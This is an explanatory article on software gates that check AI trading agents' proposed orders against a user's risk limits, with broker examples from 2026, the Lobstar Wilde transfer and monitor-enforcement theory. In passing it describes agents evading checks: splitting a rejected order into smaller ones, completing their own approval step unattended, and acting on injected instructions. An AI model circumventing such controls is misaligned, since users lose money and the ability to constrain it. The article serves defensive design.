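# Checking AI trade proposals against a user's risk limits before execution

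## What is a risk envelope, and where is it checked?

A risk envelope is the set of limits a user places on a trading account, covering what the account may hold, how large a single order may be, how much it may borrow, and how far its value may fall before trading stops. A trade or an account is inside the envelope if it breaks none of these limits. Trading firms have used similar limits for as long as they have let computers place orders, which is decades, because computers make mistakes quickly.

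Ordinary investors had less need for pre-trade risk checks when they typed in their own orders, but that changed in 2026. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read a customer's brokerage account, choose a trade and send the order to the broker, in some cases without anyone approving it. A model that calls outside software step by step to pursue a goal is called an agent. Robinhood (2026), a US broker, opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May and warned in the announcement that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information.

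One safeguard is a gate, software between the agent and the market that checks each requested trade against the user's envelope and accepts or rejects it. The gate is separate from the agent, so it applies the same limits to trades requested by another model, a script or the user directly.

### The path of an order

Suppose an account holds $6,000 in cash and 100 shares of a carmaker at $40 each, for a total of $10,000. The account's owner has told an agent to buy more shares when the price looks low.

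Robinhood and several other brokers give agents access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application call functions on another company's system. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, as of June 2026, lists ten such functions. The agent starts with those that fetch positions, prices and buying power. Another function simulates an order and returns warnings, one places the order, and one cancels it. The simulation is a separate call, and nothing in the list requires the agent to run it before placing an order. Its warnings are therefore at most a soft limit, which warns the agent but can be overridden, whereas a hard limit blocks the action.

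According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in one dedicated account.

After reading the account and some news, the agent proposes buying 50 shares of a carmaker at no more than $40 each. A gate checks this proposal against the limits in the user's risk envelope, using the account's cash, positions and open orders, and can refuse any proposal that breaks a limit. The gate has no access to the agent's reasons. Users can run a gate themselves, on a machine that holds the only credentials for the account, or the broker can run one on its own servers.

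Once the request has gone to the broker, it is an order. The broker knows who the customer is and what they hold there, but not what they hold elsewhere. It can refuse an order if the customer cannot pay for it or has no permission to trade the product, or if the size or price looks like a mistake.

A broker may send the order to a trading firm instead of an exchange. The Information describes how trading firms pay Robinhood for its customers' orders and execute them, hoping to earn part of the gap between buying and selling prices. Like an exchange, such a firm receives an instruction to buy 50 shares at up to $40. It can reject an order that breaks its own rules, but it doesn't know that the user wanted to keep the carmaker below half of the account.

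The completed trade is called a fill. A fill may be partial. If 30 of 50 shares are bought, the order for the other 20 stays open and could still fill later. A report of the fill travels back along the same path, and the account's holdings change, so the next proposal applies to an account with different holdings. Undoing a fill usually takes another trade at the market price at that time, so the time to check an order is before it is sent.

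### Order types, short sales and leverage

A market order buys or sells immediately at the best prices available. A limit order sets the worst price the user will accept and may wait. A gate can therefore calculate the most a limit order to buy could cost before it is placed. For 50 shares at $40, that is $2,000 plus fees. It can't do this for a market order, because the price isn't known until the order fills.

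A buyer who pays in full can lose no more than the purchase price. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and must later buy them back, so the possible loss is unlimited because the share price has no ceiling. For example, someone who shorts 50 shares at $40 receives $2,000, but if the price rises to $100, buying them back costs $5,000. An order to "sell" can mean an ordinary sale or a short sale. The example account holds 100 shares of the carmaker, so selling 100 closes the position, while selling 150 leaves the account short by 50. The gate can distinguish a sale that reduces risk from one that creates it only if it has the account's current position.

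Exposure is the market value of what the account holds or owes in one instrument, such as a particular share, or in a group of them. Short positions count toward it as much as holdings do. Leverage is total exposure divided by the account's value after subtracting debts. An investor with $10,000 who borrows $5,000 and buys $15,000 of shares has leverage of 1.5. If prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $13,500, the account's value after debts falls 15% to $8,500, and leverage rises to about 1.6 without any new trades.

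### The usual limits

Here is a possible envelope for the $10,000 account, with the agent's proposal set against each limit. The amounts are illustrative.

| Limit | The user's setting | Buying 50 more carmaker shares at up to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | US-listed shares only | Passes |
| Order size | At most $2,500 | $2,000: passes |
| Exposure per instrument | At most $5,000 | $4,000 already held plus $2,000: breaks the limit |
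| Total exposure | At most $9,000 | $6,000: passes |
| Leverage | At most 1, so no borrowing | 0.6: passes |
| Trading volume per day | At most $4,000 | $2,000, the first trade of the day: passes |
| Loss level that stops trading | No purchases once the account is 15% below its previous peak | Peak of $10,500, so about 5% below: passes |

A trade is outside the envelope if it breaks any one limit. For example, an order may be small enough and the account may have the cash for it, but the user's holdings after the trade would break a limit.

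These limits catch different failures. The cap on order size blocks a single oversized order, but it doesn't stop an agent from buying and selling the same $2,000 of shares twenty times in a day. That agent ends with the holdings it started with, but pays the gap between buying and selling prices on every round trip. The daily volume cap stops this. It is an aggregate cap, a limit on a total across many orders, so the gate must keep a running record to apply it. The loss level applies to drawdown, the fall in the account's value from its previous peak. When drawdown reaches that level, the gate halts new purchases, even if nobody has yet found the cause of the losses.

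Brokers' products cover parts of this list. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes an "AI Partition", a compartment of the client's account with limits on cash, products and trading authority. An agent can trade eligible stocks and equity options (contracts giving a right to buy or sell a share at a set price) in the partition, but it cannot borrow or sell short. The company also slows an agent's order submissions. At Robinhood, the deposit in the dedicated account limits what the agent can spend, but a limit that counts only that account leaves out any carmaker shares the customer holds in another one.

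Some instructions resemble limits but are tasks for the model. In its announcement of autonomous trading, Interactive Brokers gives this example of what a client might tell an agent: "Each morning, trim any position above 10% of my portfolio back to 8%." This works only if the model carries it out correctly every morning, so it is not a 10% cap. A risk rule that works through the model itself, by its prompt, its training or a filter belonging to that model alone, is an in-model check. The partition's limits on cash and products hold even if the model fails to follow its instructions, but nothing outside the model enforces the 10% threshold unless somebody also writes it into a gate.

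### Broker limits and surveillance

Brokers check orders before passing them on, and the US Market Access Rule requires those with direct access to exchanges to do so, but these checks serve a different purpose from a user's risk limits. Credit limits protect the broker from customers who cannot pay, while error limits protect the market, and the broker's standing with regulators, from orders that look like accidents.

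One broker's filters show how much such checks differ from a user's risk envelope. Interactive Brokers' *Price Management Algo* explains that the company may reject orders whose size or price seems erroneous, manipulative or out of line with an orderly market, to meet its regulatory obligations. It may accept a larger order if the customer uses an order type that builds up the position gradually. Buying in small slices disturbs market prices less, but it does not help a user who wants at most $5,000 in the carmaker, because the final position is just as large.

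A user needs both their own limits and the broker's checks, because each can catch trades the other misses. The example trade would pass the broker's checks, since the customer has the money, the price is normal, and 50 shares is too few to affect the market. Only the user's own cap would block it. But if the agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $400 a share for five shares of another $40 stock, the most the trade can cost is $2,000, which is within every limit in the table. The broker's price filter is the check likely to catch that error.

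Surveillance takes place after orders are placed, when brokers, exchanges and regulators search trading records for patterns that no single order reveals, such as a series of orders that someone placed to mislead others and then withdrew. Robinhood has a smaller-scale version for agents. It notifies the customer of each trade, and support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This helps settle disputes, but only after the shares are in the account.

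At Interactive Brokers, revoking a misbehaving agent's access does not automatically cancel its pending or partly filled orders. Someone has to cancel those separately, and until then a gate must keep counting them toward the user's risk limits.

### Trading agents at retail brokers in 2026

Public, a US broker smaller than Robinhood, has a fair claim to have launched trading agents first, although Semafor called Robinhood's May launch a first of its kind for retail investors. According to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We're Excited for in 2027*, Public introduced its built-in agents in March and released them to all users in August. Robinhood's first version handled only shares and required users to connect their own agent. At about the same time, Interactive Brokers took a more cautious step by letting clients link their accounts to Claude and have it draft trades. Every order still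 needed the client's approval, as Chmiel (2026) reported on 1 June in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*.

By the autumn, the technical hurdle was gone. At the end of September, Robinhood began giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to built-in agents that take instructions in plain English, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to seek approval before each trade. The approval setting is on by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect outside agents.

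Interactive Brokers used to require clients to approve each order, but on 21 October it announced that eligible clients could authorize an agent to submit orders without doing so. Its product page still describes the service as planned for clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singapore companies, so it is unclear how many people can use it yet. Charles Schwab has moved more slowly. On 15 October it outlined a limited pilot in which traders can connect one AI model to its systems. Schwab keeps control of the login and does not let the model move client money, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

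It is hard to say how much trading this amounts to. Roberts reports that over 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, and that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be around 200 times per account. If those were orders, hardly any customer could be approving them by hand. But "transacting" may well include price look-ups and other calls that move no money.

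The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 supervisory report that AI agents could act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA advised brokers to build in safeguards and track what agents do. It is not settled who pays for an agent's mistakes. Robinhood's terms put the risk of an agent's orders on the customer, so customers have a strong reason to want limits that do not depend on the agent behaving well.

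### Judging the action instead of the agent

Customers of Robinhood's built-in service can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and other customers connect agents the broker has never seen. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Interactive Brokers also does not review the output of the AI platforms that clients connect. These legal disclaimers reflect a real difficulty, because nobody, including the broker and the customer, can inspect the reasoning behind every trade from every version of every model.

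Researchers who build trading agents often treat risk control as part of the agent. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists drawdown controls and compliance checks among an agent's own capabilities, alongside finding promising trades. A user with three such agents has three sets of risk rules to understand, and must revisit them whenever a model changes.

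A gate's answer depends only on the proposed action, the current state of the account and the envelope, not on who or what proposed the action or why. The same proposal on the same account gets the same answer even if someone replaced the model overnight, the agent read a news article containing a malicious instruction, or the user hit the wrong key. The central claim for this design is therefore that the check does not depend on trusting or understanding whatever proposed the action.

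The claim is narrow. An agent with poor judgment can make one bad purchase after another inside the envelope, and the gate will accept them until they reach a limit, perhaps the loss level. The claim also assumes that the agent has no other way into the account. Interactive Brokers warns clients that linking browser-based and similar agents gives them full control of the account, "without any controls or limits". Such an agent can log in as the customer would and press the same buttons. Cohen (2026) reported on 28 October, in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, that Schwab is blocking agents that try to log in on clients' behalf.

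## How does the gate decide on a proposal?

In the carmaker example, the gate added a $2,000 order to $4,000 of holdings and compared the total with a $5,000 cap. The sum was simple because the account had one agent and no open orders. Real accounts are often more complicated. Several orders may be open at once, two models may propose trades in the same second, and the gate has to allow for open orders that may never fill.

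### From proposal to order

A gate can handle all of this with seven steps:

1. Parse the proposal into a fixed format: account, action, instrument, buy or sell, quantity, order type, limit price and an identifying number. Reject it if a required field is missing or if it contains a field the format does not define.
2. Load the account's cash, holdings and open orders, and a fresh price for each instrument involved. Reject the proposal if any of these is missing or too old.
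3. Compute the worst state the account could reach if the proposal went ahead.
4. Test that state, and the proposal itself, against every limit in the envelope.
5. If every test passes, reserve the part of each limit that the proposal could use up.
6. Send the order to the broker, or return a rejection to whoever made the proposal.
7. Log the proposal, the data, the result of each test and the reason for the decision.

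No step involves a language model, so the user can replay any past decision from the log. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of agents that trade options, recommends this arrangement, with limits on position size and losses in deterministic code between the model and the broker, where the model cannot rewrite them.

The gate should reject proposals with unknown fields, because ignoring a field that changes the order is dangerous. For example, a broker might accept an optional field that makes the quantity count blocks of 100 shares. A gate that ignored this field would check an order for 20 shares while the broker bought 2,000. For the same reason, the gate should write the order from its own parsed copy instead of forwarding the agent's text.

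Malformed proposals are common enough that the gate needs a rule for them. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran two of Anthropic's Claude models in a simulated market, with a decision due every minute for 12 minutes. The software treated any reply it could not parse as a decision to do nothing. About 7% of the sessions with Haiku 5.5 and 8% of those with Sonnet 5.5 contained at least one such reply. If a gate guessed what the model meant, it would be checking its own guess instead of the model's proposal.

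The identifying number lets the gate recognize repeated proposals. An agent that gets no answer may send the same proposal again, and without the number the gate could buy twice. *Risk Controls*, the documentation of a small open-source trading platform, describes a cruder check that rejects a duplicate order arriving within half a second of the original.

A market order has no limit price, so the gate must assume one. For options, the US exchange operator Cboe takes the best price on the opposite side of the market and adjusts it by a set dollar amount, according to its *Pre-Trade Limits*. The result is still an estimate, so a gate that needs a firm ceiling can turn the market order into a limit order at the assumed price, though the order may then not fill.

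The gate rejects a proposal that breaks even one limit, so it has to run every test in step 4. In an example from Trading Technologies' *Risk Limits*, part of the manual for a professional trading platform, a trader enters an order for two spreads, each of which buys one futures contract and sells another. The order is within the size limit, and the position in each contract stays under its cap. The platform still rejects the order because the total position in one of the two products could reach eight contracts, which is over that product's limit.

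### The worst-case position

Step 3 takes little computing for a position in one instrument. Each open order may fill or not, so ten open orders have 1,024 possible outcomes even without partial fills, but the gate needs to look at only two of them.

Let q be the number of shares the account holds, negative if it is short. Let B be the total number of shares in open buy orders and S the total in open sell orders, counting the new proposal as an open order. If b of the B shares and s of the S shares eventually fill, the position becomes q + b − s. The position is highest, at q + B, if every buy fills and no sell does, and lowest, at q − S, if every sell fills and no buy does.

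Exposure depends on the size of the position, whether long or short, and in any range of numbers the one farthest from zero is at one of the ends. The gate can therefore test:

worst-case exposure = price × the larger of |q + B| and |q − S|

The bars denote absolute value, so a short position of 20 counts as 20. If the result is within the cap, no combination of fills can take the position over the cap at that price. Price changes are a separate problem, which comes up with passive breaches.

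Suppose an account holds 70 shares at $100, with open orders to buy 35 and sell 90. The position could end anywhere between 105 shares and a short position of 20, so the worst-case exposure is $10,500. The net position of 15 shares would be correct only if every order filled, and the sells may not fill. A short position of 20 is small, but it violates the user's limits if they forbid short sales.

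Professional risk systems use the same arithmetic. Trading Technologies' *Account position examples* adds the current position, the open orders on one side and the possible fill of the new order, then compares the total with the maximum. CME Group's *Calculating ICC Limits*, from the operator of the largest US futures exchanges, calculates "long usage" as open buys plus contracts bought minus contracts sold, and reverses buys and sells for the short side. In one of its examples, an order to buy 15 contracts raises long usage to 15. When 5 of them fill, usage stays at 15 because 10 are still open and 5 have been bought.

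CME's version resets positions to zero every afternoon, so it limits what an account trades in a day without counting what the account already held. This would be a mistake in a user's gate, because a user who wants at most $10,000 in a stock needs a gate that starts each morning from the actual holdings.

Applying the formula to every proposal can also stop an account that is already over its cap from reducing its position. Suppose the stock rises to $150, so that 70 shares are worth $10,500 against a cap of $10,000, and the user proposes selling 10. Since the sale may not fill, |q + B| is still 70 shares, and the gate would refuse the sale even though it would reduce the excess. The gate should instead test only the end of the range that the proposal moves. A sale lowers q − S and doesn't change q + B, so the gate checks only that the account would not become too short, and allows the sale.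 CME's separate long and short limits have this effect. *Order Entry Risk Management*, from the US derivatives exchange Bitnomial, describes an extreme case in which a risk manager sets an account's limit to zero and the account can then send only orders that close positions.

The two-ended test can be too strict for linked orders. A calendar spread is a single order to buy a futures contract for one month and sell one for another, so neither half can fill without the other, and treating them as independent would overstate the risk. While such an order is open, CME counts only 15% of the matched quantity on each side, so a spread of 100 contracts uses 15 of the long limit and 15 of the short limit. The 15% is a judgment about how far the two months' prices can drift apart. A gate for an ordinary investor can count the full amount and accept that it will wrongly reject some proposals.

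### Two models and one cap

Suppose two models trade for the same account, and the user has capped each stock at $10,000. The account holds 70 shares of one stock at $100. Model A has an open order to buy 20 more at $99, and model B also proposes buying some.

| What the gate counts | Holdings | A's open order | New proposals | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B buys 15 at $100, open order ignored | $7,000 | not counted | $1,500 | $8,500 | Passes |
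| B buys 15 at $100, open order included | $7,000 | $1,980 | $1,500 | $10,480 | Fails |
| One model buys 10 at $100 | $7,000 | $1,980 | $1,000 | $9,980 | Passes |
| Both models buy 10 at $100 | $7,000 | $1,980 | $2,000 | $10,980 | Fails |

These totals value each order at its own limit price. If everything were priced at $100, as in the formula, B's order for 15 would bring the total to $10,500 and still fail. Near a cap, the choice of price can change whether an order passes, so the cautious approach is to value an open buy at the higher of its limit price and the market price.

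Model B's order for 15 shares looks harmless if the gate checks only holdings. A check inside model B would probably pass it too, unless the check had access to model A's orders. Trading firms face a similar problem with traders who share a limit. In another example from Trading Technologies' *Risk Limits*, three accounts share a cap of five contracts and have bought one each. The platform then rejects an order from any of them for more than two further contracts.

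The last two rows of the table show a timing problem. Each model proposes buying 10 shares, and the proposals arrive together. If the gate processes them side by side, both checks read $7,000 held and $1,980 open. Each adds $1,000, gets $9,980 and passes. The gate sends both orders, and the account can now reach $10,980. Each calculation was correct when the gate made it, but was out of date as soon as the gate sent the other order.

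To prevent this, the gate must combine the check and the reservation in one indivisible (atomic) step. It locks the account's record, runs the tests, records the reservation for the first proposal, and only then unlocks the record for the next. The first model's $1,000 order leaves $20 of room, so the gate rejects the second model's order. Milliseconds may decide which model goes first, but the cap holds either way. The lock has to cover the whole account because orders in two different stocks can each stay within their own caps but together exceed the cap on total exposure.

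The gate must also make the reservation before it sends the order, because another proposal could arrive before the broker confirms. Trading Technologies' *Portfolio Calculations and Trade Out* describes a similar method for borrowing limits. The platform works out the worst-case deposit that an account's positions and open orders could require, reserves that amount from the account's credit, and rejects any new order that could require more than the credit left.

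If the broker rejects the order, the gate releases the reservation. If the broker doesn't answer, the gate has to keep it, because the order may still have reached the market.

### Partial fills and stale data

A fill turns a reservation into a holding. If 12 of model A's 20 shares fill, the account holds 82 shares and has an order for 8 open. It could still hold at most 90 shares. The gate should release a reservation only when the broker confirms that the rest of the order has been cancelled, has expired or was never accepted. A request to cancel is not enough, because the order can fill before the request reaches the broker.

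Partial fills cause errors when the gate reads holdings and open orders at slightly different moments. Suppose it reads the holdings just before the 12 shares fill and the open orders just after. The holdings still show 70 shares, while the open order has shrunk to 8. The calculation omits 12 shares, and the gate could approve $1,200 too much. If the gate reads the open orders before the fill and the holdings after, it counts the 12 shares twice, which is safer but needlessly blocks trades. A gate that keeps its own record of every order and updates it after each fill avoids both errors, as long as it regularly compares the record with the broker's.

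A dropped connection can leave gaps in that record. Bitnomial cancels an account's open orders if its connection drops, and points the customer to separate data feeds to check for missed fills. The gate doesn't have a reliable starting position until it has checked those feeds.

Old prices are just as harmful. If the stock was $80 yesterday and is $100 now, a gate using yesterday's price would value the 70 shares at $5,600. After adding A's open order and B's 15 shares, it would calculate a total of $9,080 and approve an order that should fail because the correct total is $10,480. The gate therefore needs a maximum age for each kind of data. A few seconds might suit the price of a heavily traded share, while a list of permitted instruments can be a day old.

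When data are too old or missing, the gate should fail closed, meaning it rejects anything that adds risk. The same applies if the gate itself stops responding. Otherwise an outage, or an attacker who caused one, would switch off every limit at once. The platform in *Risk Controls* rejects an order if its risk software does not respond within three seconds.

Failing closed can block a sale the user urgently wants to make while the gate is down. Letting all sales through would be unsafe because some could be short sales. Cancelling an open buy order is usually safe, even without fresh data. For anything else, the user needs a way to contact the broker directly.

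### Actions other than new orders

An agent can raise the risk in an account without proposing a new trade, so a gate that checks only new orders would miss transfers, changes to existing orders and several other actions.

Amendments are the simplest case. Suppose model A proposes changing its open order from 20 shares at $99 to 30. The broker treats the result as one order, so the gate adds only the larger version, $2,970, to the $7,000 of holdings. The total is $9,970, which passes. An increase to 31 shares would fail at $10,069. Similarly, in CME's examples, an order for 10 contracts that changes to 20 uses 20 of the limit, not 30. But if the agent cancels the old order and sends a new one for 30 shares, both could fill. The gate must then count both, for a total of $11,950, and reject the new order until the broker confirms the cancellation.

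Cancelling an order can never break a position cap, because it only narrows the range between q − S and q + B, so Nandi and colleagues' gates always allow cancellations. This rule is sensible for limits on position size, but not for every envelope. For example, an investor may have a stop order, which sells the shares if the price falls to a set level. Cancelling it leaves the position unchanged but removes the protection against a fall. If the user requires a stop order for every holding, the gate needs a separate test for cancellations that would remove one.

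Closing one side of a hedge can also increase risk, even though it reduces a position. In an example from Trading Technologies, a trader with $1,000 of credit has sold two December futures on the S&P 500 share index and bought two March ones. The two positions largely offset each other, so the trader has to put down a deposit of only $440. The trader then tries to buy back the December contracts, which would leave the March contracts with nothing to offset them. Although this order closes a position, the platform still calculates the deposit that the remaining positions could require and compares it with the trader's credit. A user's gate should likewise test the whole account as it would stand after the trade, not only the instrument in the order.

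Exercising an option changes an account's holdings without a stock market order. A standard US call option gives the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price. If the account in the example exercised one, its holding would rise from 70 shares to 170, worth $17,000, which exceeds the $10,000 cap. The gate can refuse a request to exercise. But if the account has sold an option, the gate can't stop the buyer from exercising it, so it has to count those shares when the agent proposes the sale. Losses on options raise further problems, which are part of the question of what a gate can guarantee.

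Withdrawals affect any limit that depends on the account's value, even when no trade takes place. The earlier investor has $15,000 of shares, $5,000 of debt and leverage of 1.5. If an agent borrows another $2,000 and withdraws it, the investor's own stake falls to $8,000 and leverage rises to almost 1.9.

Anyone who can raise the cap can get any trade approved, so the gate should accept limit changes only from the user, through a channel the agent can't reach. If the user lowers the cap from $10,000 to $8,000, the $7,000 of holdings still fit, but model A's open order could take the total to $8,980. The gate should therefore recheck all open orders when a limit changes and cancel those that no longer fit. In Nandi and colleagues' simulation, the cap depends on how much others are offering to trade, so it can shrink while an order is open, but the gate checks it only when an order arrives.

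### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency in a transfer, which a gate for trades alone would not have checked. Its builder, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a crypto wallet holding $50,000 and access to trading software. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

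Pash, who blogs as pashpashpash, explained what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session crashed because the name of a software function exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned that it had been sending tokens, but not that its wallet already held about 52 million of them. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 of tokens, checked its balance afterwards, mistook its whole balance for the purchase it had just made, and sent all of it.

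Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at $441,000 and reported that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Finder, a consumer finance site, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attribute the transfer to a misread request. Pash says the agent read the size of the request correctly but was wrong about its own balance, and his account is more convincing because he had access to the agent's records. He also ruled out a hack or a malicious instruction.

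A gate with a limit of $500 per transfer would have caught the proposal without detecting the faulty memory. Multiplying the number of tokens by their price would have given a value about 900 times the limit. The gate would have to cover transfers, because the purchase that came before was an ordinary $300 trade that any reasonable limit on trades would have allowed.

The price is a weak point because the token was only days old and its quoted value was more than ten times what the recipient got. A gate without a reliable price would have to block transfers by default, including small gifts. A limit on the share of a holding that can leave at once, say 5%, needs no price and would have stopped this transfer.

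### Reject, shrink or ask

If a proposal breaks a limit, the gate can reject it, shrink it until it fits, or message the user and wait for a reply. For example, Model B's order for 15 shares would bring the account to $10,480, which is over the cap. Without the order, the account has $1,020 of room under the cap, so the gate could cut the order to 10 shares.

Rejection is the most predictable response, and it works best when the gate gives a specific reason. Trading Technologies' platform returns the required deposit and the available balance with each rejection. Nandi and colleagues gave their models the reasons for rejections, along with the latest market data, to use in their next decision. In this case, model B could propose an order for 10 shares or look for a different stock.

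An agent may also respond to a rejection by splitting the order. Nandi and colleagues note that a gate with only a per-order limit can reject one order for 60 units and then accept six orders for 10 at the same price. The gate should therefore limit both the size of each order and the total across orders. Splitting then gains the agent nothing, so the gate can freely explain its rejections.

Shrinking a trade saves a round trip to the agent, and sometimes it gives the user what they wanted. If an agent proposes selling 150 shares from an account that holds 100, selling 100 is probably closer to what the user wants than selling none. But a smaller trade can be worse than no trade. If the order is half of a hedge, shrinking it leaves the two halves unequal. If it is a payment, the recipient gets the wrong amount. The gate can't distinguish these cases unless the agent states in the proposal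 whether a smaller size is acceptable.

Asking the user suits soft limits, where the user may have a good reason to make an exception. While the gate waits, prices move and other orders fill, so it must run all its checks again when the user answers. It should also drop the request after a set time, because an approval from the morning may not make sense in the afternoon. Warning the user before they reach a limit can avoid the interruption. CME Group's *Pre-Trade Risk Management* offers alerts when an account has used a chosen percentage of its limit.

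The approval is useful only if the agent can't give it itself. The US broker tastytrade requires a simulated run before an agent can submit an order, but *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* points out that an unattended agent can complete this step on its own. The simulation can stop a careless agent, but not one that somebody has manipulated into placing the order. Seven of the systems in that study have this kind of check.

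For most users, the best default is to reject any proposal that breaks a hard limit and give the reason. For soft limits, the gate can prompt the user to decide. It can shrink an order only if the proposal allows it. Rejecting too many proposals also has drawbacks, which experiments have begun to measure.

### A working example from prediction markets

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built much of this procedure into Raven-Agent, which trades with real money on Polymarket. Contracts on this prediction market pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Raven-Agent's forecasting part, which can use a language model, estimates the probability of each outcome. Fixed code outside the model's prompt then decides which contracts to buy, how much to stake, and whether the order breaks a limit. The forecasting model can be replaced without changing the rest of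 the system.

The code sets the stake with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. In March 2026, the agent estimated an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 a barrel by the end of the month. The contract for that outcome cost 34.6 cents, so the formula gave a stake of 72.5% of the available money. Because the probability is an estimate, the code uses a quarter of that, 18.1%, or $1,812 of a $10,000 bankroll. It then reduces the stake further if the market is too thin or the total staked in the round is too large.

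Shrinking thus takes place before the risk check. The risk module itself applies five constraints:

- a cap on the stake in each trade
- a cap on total exposure across all open positions
- a cap on each event, covering all contracts that depend on it
- a stop loss, which closes a position once it has lost a set fraction of its cost
- a drawdown halt, which blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far below its peak

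The cap on each event limits repeated bets on the same event, which the other caps would not limit. Polymarket had separate contracts on oil reaching $100, $105, $110 and $120, so an agent could stay within its cap on each trade and still bet four times on the same oil price.

Unlike the other constraints, the stop loss triggers a trade without a proposal, so the software has to watch prices between proposals. The drawdown halt only blocks new positions, so existing ones can keep losing money.

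The module also rejects orders that are based on old market data or are for contracts not on an approved list, and it records a reason for each rejection. It sends the remaining orders as fill-or-kill, so each one either fills completely and immediately or is cancelled. Because no order stays in the market, this removes most of the bookkeeping for open orders and partial fills, but it also means the agent can't wait for a better offer.

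As described in the paper, the module checks only Raven-Agent's own orders. A second program on the same Polymarket account could use up the same limits undetected, unless its orders also went through the module.

Wang and colleagues tested the design by replaying 59 of the agent's past decisions under different trading rules, with the forecasts unchanged. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Adding the risk layer at the same stake cut the loss to 4.7% and the number of trades from 58 to 42. This is weak evidence for the five constraints because the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap widely, and the layer also dropped forecasts with low confidence and markets with little trading, which may explain the difference. The replay held every position until the outcome was known or until a fixed valuation date, so it did not test the stop loss.

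## Which limits can be guaranteed before a trade?

Raven-Agent's software can check its caps on stakes and exposure before an order goes out. It can't check the stop loss in advance, because losses depend on prices after the trade. Every gate controls which orders reach the market but not how prices move, so it can guarantee some limits and can only respond when the account breaks others.

Given correct data, a gate can exactly enforce a limit on order size and a list of permitted instruments. It can also ensure that exposure is within its cap at the moment of a trade. It can't guarantee that exposure will still be within the cap an hour later, or that losses will stay below a set level.

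### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied the general form of this problem, in which a monitor watches a program's actions one at a time and stops the program if its next action would violate a policy. The monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point, and no later action can repair it.

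The limit "no order above $2,500" is a safety property. The rule "the account should eventually hold some bonds" isn't one, because an agent that has bought no bonds for a year could still buy some tomorrow. The gate can therefore never detect a violation of this rule, and rejecting other orders wouldn't make the agent buy bonds.

The gate can't check some rules because it has access only to what the agent did, not what it would have done otherwise. Suppose the user doesn't want messages from strangers to influence the agent's trades. Checking this requires knowing which orders the agent would have placed if the messages had never arrived. Schneider showed that, for the same reason, monitors can enforce policies on information flow only by enforcing something stricter. Here, the stricter rule might be to cut off the agent's access to messages.

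Rules stricter than the user's limits can block trades the user would have allowed. A gate that caps a holding at $9,000 also enforces a $10,000 cap, but it rejects a purchase that would bring the holding to $9,500. In the extreme case, a gate can enforce every safety property by rejecting every trade.

Schneider also found safety properties that no monitor can enforce, because a monitor can't stop time. His example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Interactive Brokers' sample instruction to trim large positions "each morning" has the same problem. If a position is still above 10% of the portfolio at noon, the agent has broken the rule by failing to trim it, which rejecting orders could not have prevented.

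Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this exception into a general test. They separate events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can prevent the event that completes each violation. For example, it can enforce a ban on logins for three minutes after a failure by refusing the logins. But it can't ensure that a delivery follows each request within three minutes, because the violation is complete when the third minute passes, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

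Neither paper discusses trading, but a price change is clearly an event that a gate can only observe. "No purchases after a 15% drawdown" is therefore like the ban on logins. The gate can't prevent the drawdown, but it can refuse the purchases. "The account must never lose more than 15%" is like the delivery rule, because a price change can complete the violation. The same test sorts the other common limits:

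| Limit | What can break it | What the gate can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | An order | No order for anything else goes out |
| Order size | An order | No larger order goes out |
| Exposure in dollars | An order or a price change | The limit holds at the moment of the trade |
| Leverage | An order, a withdrawal or a price change | The limit holds at the moment of the trade or withdrawal |
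| Loss or drawdown | A price change | No new purchases after the loss reaches the set level |

### Blocking orders and adding them

A gate can do more than stop an agent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors with different powers. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, which in trading means cutting off the agent's access. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, as a gate does when it rejects one proposal. An insertion automaton can add actions, such as a sale when a loss stop triggers. An edit automaton can drop and add actions. A gate needs both powers to shrink an order, because it drops the original and sends a smaller one.

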